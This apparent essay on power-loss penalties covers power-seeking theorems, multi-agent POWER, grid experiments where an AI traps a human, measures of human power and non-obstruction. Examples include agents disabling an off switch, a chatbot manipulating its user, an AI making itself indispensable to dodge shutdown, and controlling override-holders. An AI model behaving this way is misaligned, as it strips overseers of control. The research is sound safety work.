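Designers could remove the tendency by attaching a large enough penalty to every way of staying on. The robot would then shut down regardless of its task, which would make it useless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* describes a decision-maker like this, which picks the same option whatever its goal, and the theorems do not apply to it. The paper also argues that training methods are useful largely because designers can direct them at different tasks, and that this flexibility produces the tendency to seek power. A useful household robot must be able to stay on and wash dishes without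 being penalized, and that is enough for the swap argument to apply.

Whether the remaining tendency is dangerous depends on what the unpenalized options are. If all of them are chores done with the doors open, a robot that prefers them to shutdown may be what its owner wants. If some let the robot gain power in ways the formula misses, the penalty has steered it towards those options. The theorems don't separate these cases because they depend only on the number of end states, not on what happens in them.

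*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes how the worse case could arise. In its example, an AI's goal of protecting human welfare rules out killing people but not making them less likely to use their power to override the AI. If the goal adds up welfare across a whole population, controlling the few people who hold the override reduces the total only by their small share. People could then formally keep an override that they can never use.

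A power-loss penalty might do better than a welfare goal here, since people who can no longer override an AI have lost power, but only if its formula measured whether they could actually use the override. Clark also assumes that the AI treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. He accepts that, under certain conditions, an AI unsure of its goal would prefer to let people overrule it.

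## Whether an AI's gains come at others' expense

The second premise of the argument for the penalty is that an AI's gains in power reduce the power of others. Turner and colleagues supported it only with a conjecture, and Thorstad notes that they gave no extended argument for it. He considers one argument they might have used, that an agent that wants to preserve its options will take as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to close those options off. He responds by citing Gallow, who argues that an agent can tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible.

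Tarsney also treats the harm to people as a separate premise, and he lists several reasons for believing it. An AI's success in gaining power might itself disempower humanity. The AI might use its power to achieve a final goal that is disastrous for people. Or attacking people might be its best way to gain power, since they could threaten that power later. If the harm comes only from using the power, others may lose nothing while the AI gains it, and the penalty applies only later. Only an AI that plans far ahead would take that later penalty into account.

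### POWER with several players

Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games in which several players choose their actions at the same time. Each player i has a type, tᵢ, which settles what the player wants and which comes from a random draw. A strategy gives the probability of each action for each type. If σ stands for all the players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's, the definition is:

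POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the reward player i expects from action aᵢ, given its type and the other players' strategies. The maximum is over the player's actions, and E is the average over its types. POWER is the best expected reward a player could get if nobody else changed strategy, averaged over the goals the player might have.

Suppose the resident of the flat is equally likely to want to cook or to read in the study, and gets a reward of 1 for doing whichever they want and 0 otherwise. The resident's POWER is 1 if the robot keeps out of the way and 1/2 if the robot blocks the kitchen all day.

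The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula. A resident who stays in bed has as much POWER as one who gets up and cooks, because both could cook. A player who changes only its own strategy can therefore raise or lower other players' POWER, but never its own.

### Games of pure conflict

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, whatever they do. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone, and in no other case. The proof is short:

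1. For any type, a player's best action earns at least as much as the mix of actions that its strategy actually picks.
2. Averaged over types, a player's POWER is therefore at least as high as the reward it actually expects.
3. The rewards that all the players actually expect add up to c, so their POWERs add up to at least c.
4. The two totals are equal only if every player's strategy already does as well as its best action for every type, which is what an equilibrium means.

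In a chess game between two beginners, the players' total POWER can exceed c, the sum of their rewards. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, c is 0. But each beginner plays badly enough that the other could win with the right moves, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2.

In matching pennies, a simpler constant-sum game, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and player 2, which we suppose is an AI, gets the opposite. Four combinations of strategies give the following figures, where "mixes" means playing heads half the time at random.

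| Player 1 | Player 2 (AI) | Player 1's POWER | AI's POWER | AI's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes | Always heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixes | Mixes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads | Mixes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If player 1 mixes evenly and the AI always plays heads, player 1 has a POWER of 1 because it could win every round by playing heads too. The AI has a POWER of 0 because no strategy earns more than 0 on average against an even mix. If the AI then starts mixing evenly as well, the game reaches its equilibrium. The AI's POWER stays at 0, but player 1's drops from 1 to 0. With a baseline of 1 and λ = 1, the AI now loses 1 per round, although it has gained neither POWER nor reward. In this game, a power-loss penalty therefore penalizes the AI for playing well. To avoid the penalty, the AI would have to stay predictable, and if it kept playing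 heads, it would lose every round once player 1 noticed.

A penalty that applies when an AI becomes unbeatable is absurd for a program meant to win games. But designers might well want one for an AI that people may need to overrule, because people's ability to exploit its mistakes is then a form of control.

The table also includes a case where the AI gains POWER without reducing player 1's. Suppose both players are mixing and player 1 slips into always playing heads. The AI's POWER rises from 0 to 1, while player 1's stays at 0. The penalty would therefore be zero even if the AI caused the slip by misleading player 1. So the second premise can fail even when the players' interests are completely opposed. It holds exactly if everyone plays as well as possible both before and after a change. Total POWER is then c both times, so one player's gain equals the others' combined loss.

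In the last row, the AI always plays tails against player 1, who always plays heads, and the AI wins every round. Player 1 could win by switching to tails, so player 1's POWER is still 1 and the AI is not penalized.

### Objections to the theorem

In a comment on Stavrianos's post, adamShimi thought that the theorem only formalized the obvious point that in a game where not everyone can win, better play by one side leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had expected the total POWER in a constant-sum game to be constant whatever the players did. He valued the theorem as a step towards proving a broader intuition, that when people's goals conflict in a world like ours, one person's gain in power must, after some point, be another's loss.

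Stavrianos wrote in a reply that improving your actions lowers your opponents' POWER without changing your own. This holds when the AI starts mixing heads and tails, but not in general. For example, if player 1 always plays heads and the AI switches from heads to tails, the AI's reward rises from −1 to 1 and player 1's POWER doesn't change.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it odd that the players' total POWER should be greatest when everyone plays badly. He suggested a second concept, "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total in a zero-sum game. Turner answered that this would make a varying quantity look constant, and that intuitions about power are wrong here. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. Basing the penalty on useful power would have an advantage, since players who all improved equally would keep their shares and nobody would be penalized. But the penalty would then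 also ignore people losing the ability to exploit an AI's mistakes, even when they rely on that ability.

adamShimi raised a practical difficulty as well. The definition takes the other players' strategies as given, so calculating anyone's POWER requires finding out what everyone else will do. In a power-loss penalty, the strategy that matters most is the AI's own. A change in the AI's plans can change other people's measured power before the AI has acted on them.

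### Shared and partly shared goals

Now suppose both players in matching pennies get 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. If the AI plays heads and tails with equal probability, player 1's POWER is 0. If the AI settles on heads, player 1's POWER rises to 1, and once player 1 settles on heads too, both have a POWER of 1. Predictability, which was a weakness when the players were opponents, now helps them both. This AI would incur no penalty for reducing player 1's power, because its best strategy raises that power.

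Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as it could have in the best case. This can't be true of every equilibrium. If both players choose among their actions with equal probability, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, yet both have a POWER of 0. Players with shared goals can gain power together, but they still have to coordinate. An assistant that shares its user's goals may also empower that user while disempowering a bystander.

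Most situations lie between these extremes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An AI earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But its defection cuts the most the other player can get, and so that player's POWER, from 3 to 1. If the baseline is 3, any λ above 1/2 makes the penalty larger than the gain, and the AI cooperates. The penalty's designers would want this result, but the AI would also keep cooperating with someone who always defects.

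These payoffs fit the figures in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up from the same project. The paper aimed to measure how far players' interests agree in any game, then relate that measure to the scarcity of POWER. One candidate measure is the highest total reward the players can reach together minus the sum of the highest rewards each could get alone. It equals 0 when the players share goals, 0 − 2 = −2 for matching pennies, and 4 − 6 = −2 for the prisoner's dilemma.

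The last two scores are equal only because of the arbitrary reward sizes, as the post acknowledges. A penalty has very different effects in the two games, so a designer could not use this score to tell where a penalty would help. The post leaves open how agreement between players relates to the scarcity of POWER.

A commenter, Pattern, asked Stavrianos whether gains in POWER still tend to come at others' expense outside constant-sum games. Stavrianos said this was a conjecture, proven only for the constant-sum extreme. Pattern then pointed out that a game has a fixed list of moves, but in life people can invent new ones, such as futures contracts. An invention may give its inventor more options without removing anyone else's.

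### Two agents on a grid

An AI in a game that lasts one round cannot gather resources or move to a better position. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents that move around a grid over many steps. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They assumed that an AI would learn so much faster than people that, from its point of view, the human would seem to stand still. Their procedure had four steps:

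1. Draw a random reward function for each agent, with a reward between 0 and 1 for every state. A state is a pair of positions, one for each agent.
2. Train the human to act optimally while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and train the AI to act optimally against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average the discounted future reward that each agent gets from each state.

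Each agent's POWER is its average, scaled as in the single-agent formula. The human's figure differs from Stavrianos's definition because it measures what the human's old policy earns once the AI has adapted to it, rather than the best the human could do in response. A human who adapted in turn would keep more power, so the experiments may overstate what the human loses.

The smallest grid was three cells by three, and both agents could occupy the same cell. When they had identical reward functions, their POWERs were equal in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the centre for both.

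When the reward functions were independent, so that knowing one agent's goal gave no information about the other's, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Across all states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, on a scale from −1, where one always falls in proportion as the other rises, to 1, with 0 meaning no such pattern. Harris and Suo call a negative correlation between agents with unrelated goals "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When they gave the agents the same reward function in some cases and independent ones in the rest, the correlation rose to zero only once the goals were identical in about a fifth of cases.

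They then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells, kept the goals independent, and compared a discount factor of 0.1 (short-sighted agents) with one of 0.99 (far-sighted agents). They also tried barring the agents from occupying the same cell, so that each could block the other. The correlations were as follows.

| Rule | Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
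| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, which supports the second premise as a tendency. But they are far from showing that one agent's power always falls by a fixed amount when the other's rises.

### Losses as side effects

Without blocking, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood. It was highest when the AI stood at a junction or, if far-sighted, near the middle of the maze. Those positions also lowered the human's POWER. The AI gained nothing from having the human in a dead end, so the human's loss was a side effect of where the AI chose to stand.

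Agents that can pass through each other affect each other only because of how Harris and Suo assigned the rewards. Each pair of positions has its own random reward, so when the AI moves, the rewards in the cells next to the human change. An AI at a junction has more ways to disrupt the human's plans. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the AI could not affect a human it couldn't block, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be zero. The results in the first row of the table therefore show competition between agents whose goals are independent but whose rewards depend on each other's positions, not between agents that have nothing to do with each other.

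When others lose power as a side effect of the AI's position, a penalty on those losses makes advantageous positions less rewarding for the AI. It may have to give some of them up, even though it was not trying to weaken anyone. But because the human's position makes almost no difference to the AI's own POWER, the AI could avoid some of the penalty, with little loss to itself, by helping the human into a better position, if it had a way to do so. For example, a robot that needs the hall for its work might move the resident's desk to a quieter room.

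### Gains from trapping the human

The rule against sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. In two of the states, the human stood in the same corridor cell, with the AI next to it in one and at a junction further off in the other. When short-sighted agents could pass through each other, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because the AI had fewer options in the corridor. Once the AI could block the way, the human had less POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651). The AI also had less POWER in the corridor, so both agents now did better apart. This shared interest weakened the negative correlation between their POWER from −0.54 to −0.45.

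For far-sighted agents, the same rule strengthened the negative correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to trap the human there. In Harris and Suo's example, the human's POWER was already much lower than elsewhere when the AI was still two steps from being able to block the exit.

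Here the AI does gain from the human's weakness, and the penalty suits the case well because it applies to what makes the position valuable to the AI. It would also apply before the AI springs the trap, since the human's measured power drops as soon as the AI is able to spring it. If the penalty outweighs the advantage, the AI stays away from the corridor and loses only what it would have gained at the human's expense.

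The trap mattered to the AI only if the AI looked far enough ahead. As Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, they were surprised that signs that it mattered appeared quite abruptly, somewhere above 0.9. Designers who tested only short-sighted agents in this maze would have seen two agents avoiding each other and might have concluded that no penalty was necessary.

### From a tendency to a penalty

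Squaring the correlation between two quantities gives the share of the variation in one that is linearly associated with the other. In the maze, that share is 29% for a correlation of −0.54, 20% for −0.45 and 10% for −0.32. Most of the variation in the human's POWER was not linearly associated with the AI's, and much of it came from where the human stood.

How often the AI's and the human's POWER rise together matters more for the penalty. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, the human would have more POWER in whichever of two random states gave the AI more with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This is 32% for ρ = −0.54, 35% for ρ = −0.45 and 40% for ρ = −0.32. These figures are rough because the real distributions are not exactly normal, but they suggest that the AI could often gain POWER without reducing the human's.

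An AI trying to avoid a penalty would look for the exceptions, states where it gains power without reducing anyone else's, and a far-sighted AI in a large environment has many states to choose from. Some exceptions would be unavailable, because the AI can't move directly to any state it likes and some of them depend on where the human chooses to go. Even so, a negative correlation measured among AIs that face no penalty may weaken or disappear once a penalty gives them a reason to seek out the exceptions.

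None of these experiments included a penalty, so they leave this possibility untested. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they report only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They add that real rewards are sparser than the uniform random ones they used. Harris later announced the open-source release of POWERplay, the software behind the experiments. Researchers could use it to subtract a penalty for the human's lost POWER from the AI's reward and see whether the AI gave up the junctions or found other places where it did as well.

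## How others' power and its loss are measured

The third premise of the argument for the penalty is that the measure detects reductions in others' power. A formula can miss a real loss, or it can show a loss when nobody has lost power, in which case the penalty discourages harmless actions. Designers have to decide how to score one person's power, what to compare that score with, and how to combine many people's scores.

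### Four measures of one person's power

The first measure, average attainable value, is POWER applied to a person. To calculate it, designers need a probability distribution over the person's possible reward functions, a model of how the world responds to the person's actions, and an assumption about what everyone else, including the AI, will do.

The share of reachable states can be measured without reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state as the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to reach it. With γ = 0.9, a kitchen two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If the robot parks in the hall and makes the trip five steps long, the kitchen's reachability drops to 0.59. With γ = 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters, so the detour makes no difference.

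Krakovna and colleagues applied this measure to the AI's own options, but averaging over all states gives the same kind of score for a person. Designers need a model of the world and a list of its states, so the score depends on how finely the list divides the world, which is the weakness Dreamland exposed in the theorems. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value more, which would require designers to find out what people value.

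Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that can flow from a person's actions to the later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(a; s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, which is the number of bits that seeing s′ reveals about a. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. A resident with four buttons that open four different doors has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each button opens a door at random, the resident's empowerment is 0, because seeing which door opened doesn't help identify the button they pressed. To calculate empowerment, designers need only the probability of each later state given each action and a choice of how far ahead to look.

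The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose is based on goals. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, and C(g) is the probability that they attain goal g, discounted for delay. The person's power is then:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, two goals the person is certain to attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while two goals with a probability of 1/2 each give log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. The logarithm follows from requiring that power in unconnected parts of life add up. Someone with two options at home and four at work has eight combinations, which is 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

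Because the measure favors reliability, the resident's power can rise even when they have no choice. If a lottery puts them in one of four rooms whatever they do, their power is −2 bits. If the robot abolishes the lottery and always puts them in the study, their power rises to 0.

### Allowing for human error

POWER, reachability and empowerment all assume that people make the best possible use of their options. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate C(g) from a model of how people behave when they have goal g, including their mistakes and their expectations about others. This requires more knowledge than the other measures do, and the model may be wrong.

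Suppose the robot fits a keypad to the kitchen door that allows one attempt a day, and the resident mistypes the code half the time. The right code is still available, so POWER, reachability and empowerment do not fall. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, C for the kitchen falls from 1 to 0.5. If the resident can always enter three other rooms, their power falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3.25 ≈ 1.7 bits.

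But allowing for error can make a loss of options look like a gain. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who is less likely to pick the option they want as the number of options grows. With one plausible setting of their model, the person picks correctly 53% of the time from 19 options and 17% from 100. Their power is 2.4 bits with 19 options and 1.5 bits with 100. A robot could therefore take away 81 of the 100 options without penalty. The person might welcome this for a minor choice, such as picking a sandwich, but not if the missing options included ways to overrule the robot.

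### Two people who lose rooms

Even when people make no mistakes, the measures can disagree about which of two losses is worse. Suppose person A can enter all four rooms of a building and loses access to two, while person B can enter only two and loses access to one. For average attainable value, let the rooms have random rewards as in the fork example, so that the best of k rooms has an average reward of k/(k + 1). If we ignore delay, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure both equal the logarithm of the number of rooms a person can enter.

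| Measure | Person A | A's loss | Person B | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attainable value | 0.80 → 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Logarithm of the number of options | 2 → 1 bits | 1 bit | 1 → 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Share of reachable states | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the robot's task forces it to block either A's two rooms or B's one, a penalty based on average value steers it towards blocking A's, one based on reachable states steers it towards blocking B's, and one based on the logarithm leaves it indifferent. Changing the penalty weight λ can't make these penalties agree, because λ scales both losses equally.

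B's loss is worse by average value because the best of four random rewards is usually not much better than the best of two. This depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose instead that each room has a 10% chance of containing something the person needs, worth 1, and is otherwise worth 0. The average best value is then 1 − 0.9^k, so A loses 0.15 and B loses 0.09. For people with specific needs, A's loss is therefore worse by both average value and the share of reachable states. To choose between the measures, designers must decide whether they care more about how many options people lose or how much worse their best remaining option is.

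### Swapped options

Suppose the robot locks the kitchen and unlocks the garden shed. The resident can still enter four rooms, so their empowerment is unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues gave this as a reason not to penalize reductions in empowerment. If the rewards for every room are drawn from the same distribution, average attainable value doesn't change either, and neither does Heitzig and Potham's measure.

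The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues detects the swap because it compares the two situations state by state:

loss = average over states of max(0, reachability in the baseline − reachability now)

The kitchen contributes a loss of 1 and the shed contributes 0, so the average over five rooms is 0.2. The general penalty applies the maximum only after adding up everything a person can do, so gains in one part of their life can offset losses in another. Applying the maximum to each goal separately would prevent this, but it would also penalize the robot for swaps the resident would welcome, such as replacing a broken shower with a working one in a different room.

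### What to compare with

Designers also need a baseline against which to measure losses of power. The simplest is the starting state, which Alamdari and colleagues use. It counts every loss since the AI began work, whoever caused it. If the resident lends their car to a friend, their measured power drops below the baseline, so the robot can avoid the penalty by hiding the keys beforehand.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer ate it. Agents penalized for losses of reachability or attainable reward took the dish when the losses were measured against the starting state, but not when they were measured against inaction.

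The continued-inaction baseline is the power people would have if the AI had done nothing since the start. The resident would have lent the car anyway, so the loan doesn't count. The penalty applies at every step as long as the AI's actions leave somebody worse off. Repairing the damage ends the penalty but does not cancel what has already been applied.

This gives the AI a reason to undo harm, but it may also lead the AI to undo the benefits of its task. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. With some penalties and a baseline of continued inaction, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A power-loss penalty could have a similar effect when helping one person reduces another's power. For example, a robot rewarded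 once for giving a guest the key to the study, which leaves the resident less space to work, could take the key back as soon as it has the reward.

The baseline of inaction for one step is what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action. A robot that locks a door with a key is then penalized once, and unlocking the door later neither cancels that penalty nor prevents any further one. If the robot instead holds the door shut with its arm, it is penalized at every step, because letting go would restore the resident's access.

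This baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it can also remove good reasons to repair damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that looks ahead applies when the agent opens the door, even if the agent then closes it. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

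Both inaction baselines cause trouble when the AI is doing something that it can't safely stop. If it is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash that leaves the passenger with very little power, so the AI could take away much of the passenger's power without falling below the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that the baseline should represent a safe policy, but that designing one for tasks like driving is an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead wanted the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the AI has no reason to prevent outcomes it didn't cause.

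The remaining option is to compare with a reference policy that the designers choose, such as careful driving. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a reference policy to study an AI assistant that helps one user in a space shared with a bystander. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander does worse under the assistant's policy than under the reference policy. The paper averages empowerment over the states visited in an episode, so later gains can cancel earlier losses.

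| Baseline | Losses that count | How often the penalty applies | Effect of later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All losses since the start, whoever caused them | Every step while power is below its starting level | Ends the penalty |
| Continued inaction | Losses compared with the AI never having acted | Every step while the loss lasts | Ends the penalty |
| Inaction for one step | Losses from the AI's latest action | Once for each harmful action | None |
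| Reference policy | Losses beyond those under the chosen policy | Every step or once per episode, as designers choose | Can cancel the loss if designers compare averages |

### Counting only decreases

Designers also have to decide how to count increases in someone's power. Suppose the robot lowers the resident's measured power by 0.3 and raises a neighbour's by 0.3. If only decreases count, the loss is 0.3. If all changes count, the total is 0.6, and the robot has a reason not to help the neighbour. If increases earn a reward equal to the penalty for decreases, the two cancel out, and the robot can take power from one person and give it to another without a net penalty.

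Rewarding increases also gives the AI a reason to empower people who haven't asked for it. A penalty on decreases neither encourages nor discourages helping people, so the AI needs some other reason to do it. A penalty on all changes can discourage helpful actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose AI controller discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost but would be penalized for doing so.

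However, a penalty on all changes can prevent some harm that a penalty on decreases allows. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch, which would otherwise stop them before they reached their goal. With a baseline of continued inaction, agents penalized only for decreases in their own abilities disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not. A penalty on other people's losses could discourage disabling the switch, without also penalizing increases, if it counted the ability to turn the AI off among the things people can lose.

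Counting only decreases does not rule out all compensation either. Alamdari and colleagues warn that, even with their version of this rule, an AI might do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. Their penalty depends on the state in which the AI finishes its task, so harm that the AI repairs before then adds nothing to the penalty.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a stricter standard, non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve every goal in the set as leaving it off would. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to accept correction, because people who don't know exactly what they want, or who failed to specify it, could still pursue it.

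Such an AI can't lower the person's average ability to achieve those goals, but it may still obstruct some of them. Suppose that without the robot, the resident can achieve 0.6 of the possible reward for cooking and 0.6 for studying. With the robot, the resident can achieve 1.0 for cooking but only 0.4 for studying. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so there is no penalty, but a resident who wants to study would be better off without the robot.

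Carey and Everitt (2023) formalize the idea in *Human Control*. In their model, the AI first acts in a way that may influence a person. The person then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI decides whether to obey. Carey and Everitt consider a list of different values the person might have had, each with a matching change in behaviour. The AI's policy is non-obstructive if, in every case on the list, the person does at least as well on average as they would if the AI shut down.

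One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down exactly when the user would want it to, so it serves the user's current values well. But a user who simply wanted the chatbot to obey would get a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down, so the chatbot is obstructive.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI satisfies non-obstruction if and only if it always shuts down when asked and ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they would expect to do better without the AI. The equivalence covers all changes in values and behaviour that leave a vigilant person vigilant.

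Carey and Everitt point out a loophole in this version, which compares the AI's policy with shutting down after the AI has already acted. The AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose the resident's utility would be 0.8 if they had never had a robot. The robot replaces every door handle with a lock that only it can open, which lowers the resident's utility to 0.6, or to 0.2 if the robot then shuts down. The robot passes because 0.6 is higher than 0.2. It would fail Turner's original test, which compares 0.6 with 0.8. To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt also require that shutting the AI down leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

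Even with that condition, benefits can hide a loss of control. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The AI can meet all their conditions if the cure benefits the person more than the manipulation harms them. A penalty based on a separate measure of the person's control might reflect the loss.

Their conditions are also hard to apply directly because they depend on the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt note, designers who knew that function could simply build an AI to maximize it. A power measure requires only a range of possible goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the person can still achieve their actual goal.

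### Losses spread over many people

The penalty in its general form adds up only losses, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Many small losses can, however, add up to a larger penalty than one large loss. If 100 people each lose 0.01 of measured power, the total is 1, which is more than the penalty for taking all the power of someone who has 0.8.

Adding up losses also requires a common scale. If the designers draw A's possible rewards from the range 0 to 1 and B's from the range 0 to 10, the same loss of power counts ten times as much for B. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by scoring each goal between 0 and 1 for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues let designers give each agent a different weight, which they call a caring coefficient. If designers gave bystanders a weight of zero, the assistant would incur no penalty for disempowering them.

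In large populations, a sum of decreases may also be very noisy. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in a chaotic environment leads to a very different future from inaction. Suppose the robot's trip to the shop slightly changes the traffic, and 1,000 people each end up with 0.01 more power or 0.01 less, with equal chances. The average change is zero, but about 500 people lose power, so the sum of decreases is about 5. Since almost any trip would have a similar effect, the penalty mainly encourages the robot to stay at home. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. If the robot's trip doesn't change anybody's chance of getting stuck in traffic, nobody has lost power by this standard.

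Instead of adding up losses, designers can protect whoever is worst off. One of the reward functions that Alamdari and colleagues propose depends only on the agent with the lowest expected reward. In the rooms example, this rule would let the robot cut A from four rooms to two without penalty, because the person with the fewest rooms would still have two. The robot would be penalized for cutting B from two to one. If somebody already had no power, the robot could reduce everyone else to none without penalty.

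Heitzig and Potham's formula lies between a total and a worst-off rule:

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose ξ = 1, person A has 2 bits of power and person B has 1 bit, so their combined power is 0.42. If A loses two rooms, A's power falls by one bit and combined power falls by 0.42. If B loses one room, B's power also falls by one bit, but combined power falls by 0.74.

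They also prove that taking one person from 1 bit of power to 0 reduces combined power even if k other people go from 1 bit to unlimited power, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains by one other person, while protection against gains by a billion others would require a ξ of about 30.

The formula needs a fixed list of people. If B dies and stays on the list with 0 bits, combined power falls from 0.42 to −0.32. If the designers remove B from the list, combined power rises to 2, the power of A alone, so the AI would receive no penalty for B's death. Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties in very large settings, along with questions about who counts as human.

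All these rules start from the power of individuals, but people can do some things only together. For example, the tenants of a building might be able to dismiss its robot by a majority vote. If the robot stops them from contacting each other, they lose this shared control over it. Their individual scores may barely change, because each tenant can still enter every room and had only a small chance of deciding the vote. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could also measure the power of groups by the shared goals each group can attain. The number of groups doubles with every additional person, so twenty tenants form more than a million.

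## How large the penalty must be

The fourth premise of the argument for the penalty is that the penalty outweighs the gain. Alamdari and colleagues measured how heavily the penalty must be weighted for this to hold in Craft World, a simulated grid where two agents each have to make a box and leave. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and the second agent loses another 100 if it never gets the key.

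The second agent follows a fixed routine. The first learns to maximize its own score plus w times the second agent's score. One of three behaviours is optimal, depending on w.

| First agent's behaviour | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | w < 1/90 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | 1/90 < w < 1 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | w > 1 |

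Both thresholds follow from the scores. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and prevents the second from losing 90, so it is worthwhile if 90w is more than 1. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's score by another 8 points and prevents the second from losing another 8, so it is worthwhile if w is more than 1.

The first threshold is so low because the second agent loses 100 points if it fails. If it lost 20 points instead, it would score −43 without the key, returning the key would raise its score by only 10 points, and the threshold would be 1/10.

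This reward counts the second agent's gains as well as its losses, whereas a power-loss penalty counts only losses. Such a penalty has the same thresholds if the baseline is −25, the score the second agent gets when it goes first. With a baseline of −33, the first agent incurs no penalty once it returns the key, so no penalty weight would make it wait.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring power. The AI has to leave a key somewhere after using it, and gets credit for the share of five other agents that can still reach the key. When this credit has a weight of 1, the AI leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At a weight of 5, it leaves the key in a room that four can enter, and at 25, in a common area open to all five.

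*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a weight as a budget for how much reward the AI will give up to keep an option open for others. Including the fifth agent is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 step of walking at a weight of 5, and 5 steps at a weight of 25. An AI with a weight large enough to protect most people can therefore still leave out whoever is hardest to accommodate.

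### Gain divided by loss

A penalty deters a harmful action if λ is greater than the AI's gain divided by the others' loss. In the flat, locking the kitchen door gives the robot an extra 0.5 per step and reduces the resident's measured power by 0.3, so λ must be above 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. This is why the penalty worked at λ = 2 but not at λ = 1.

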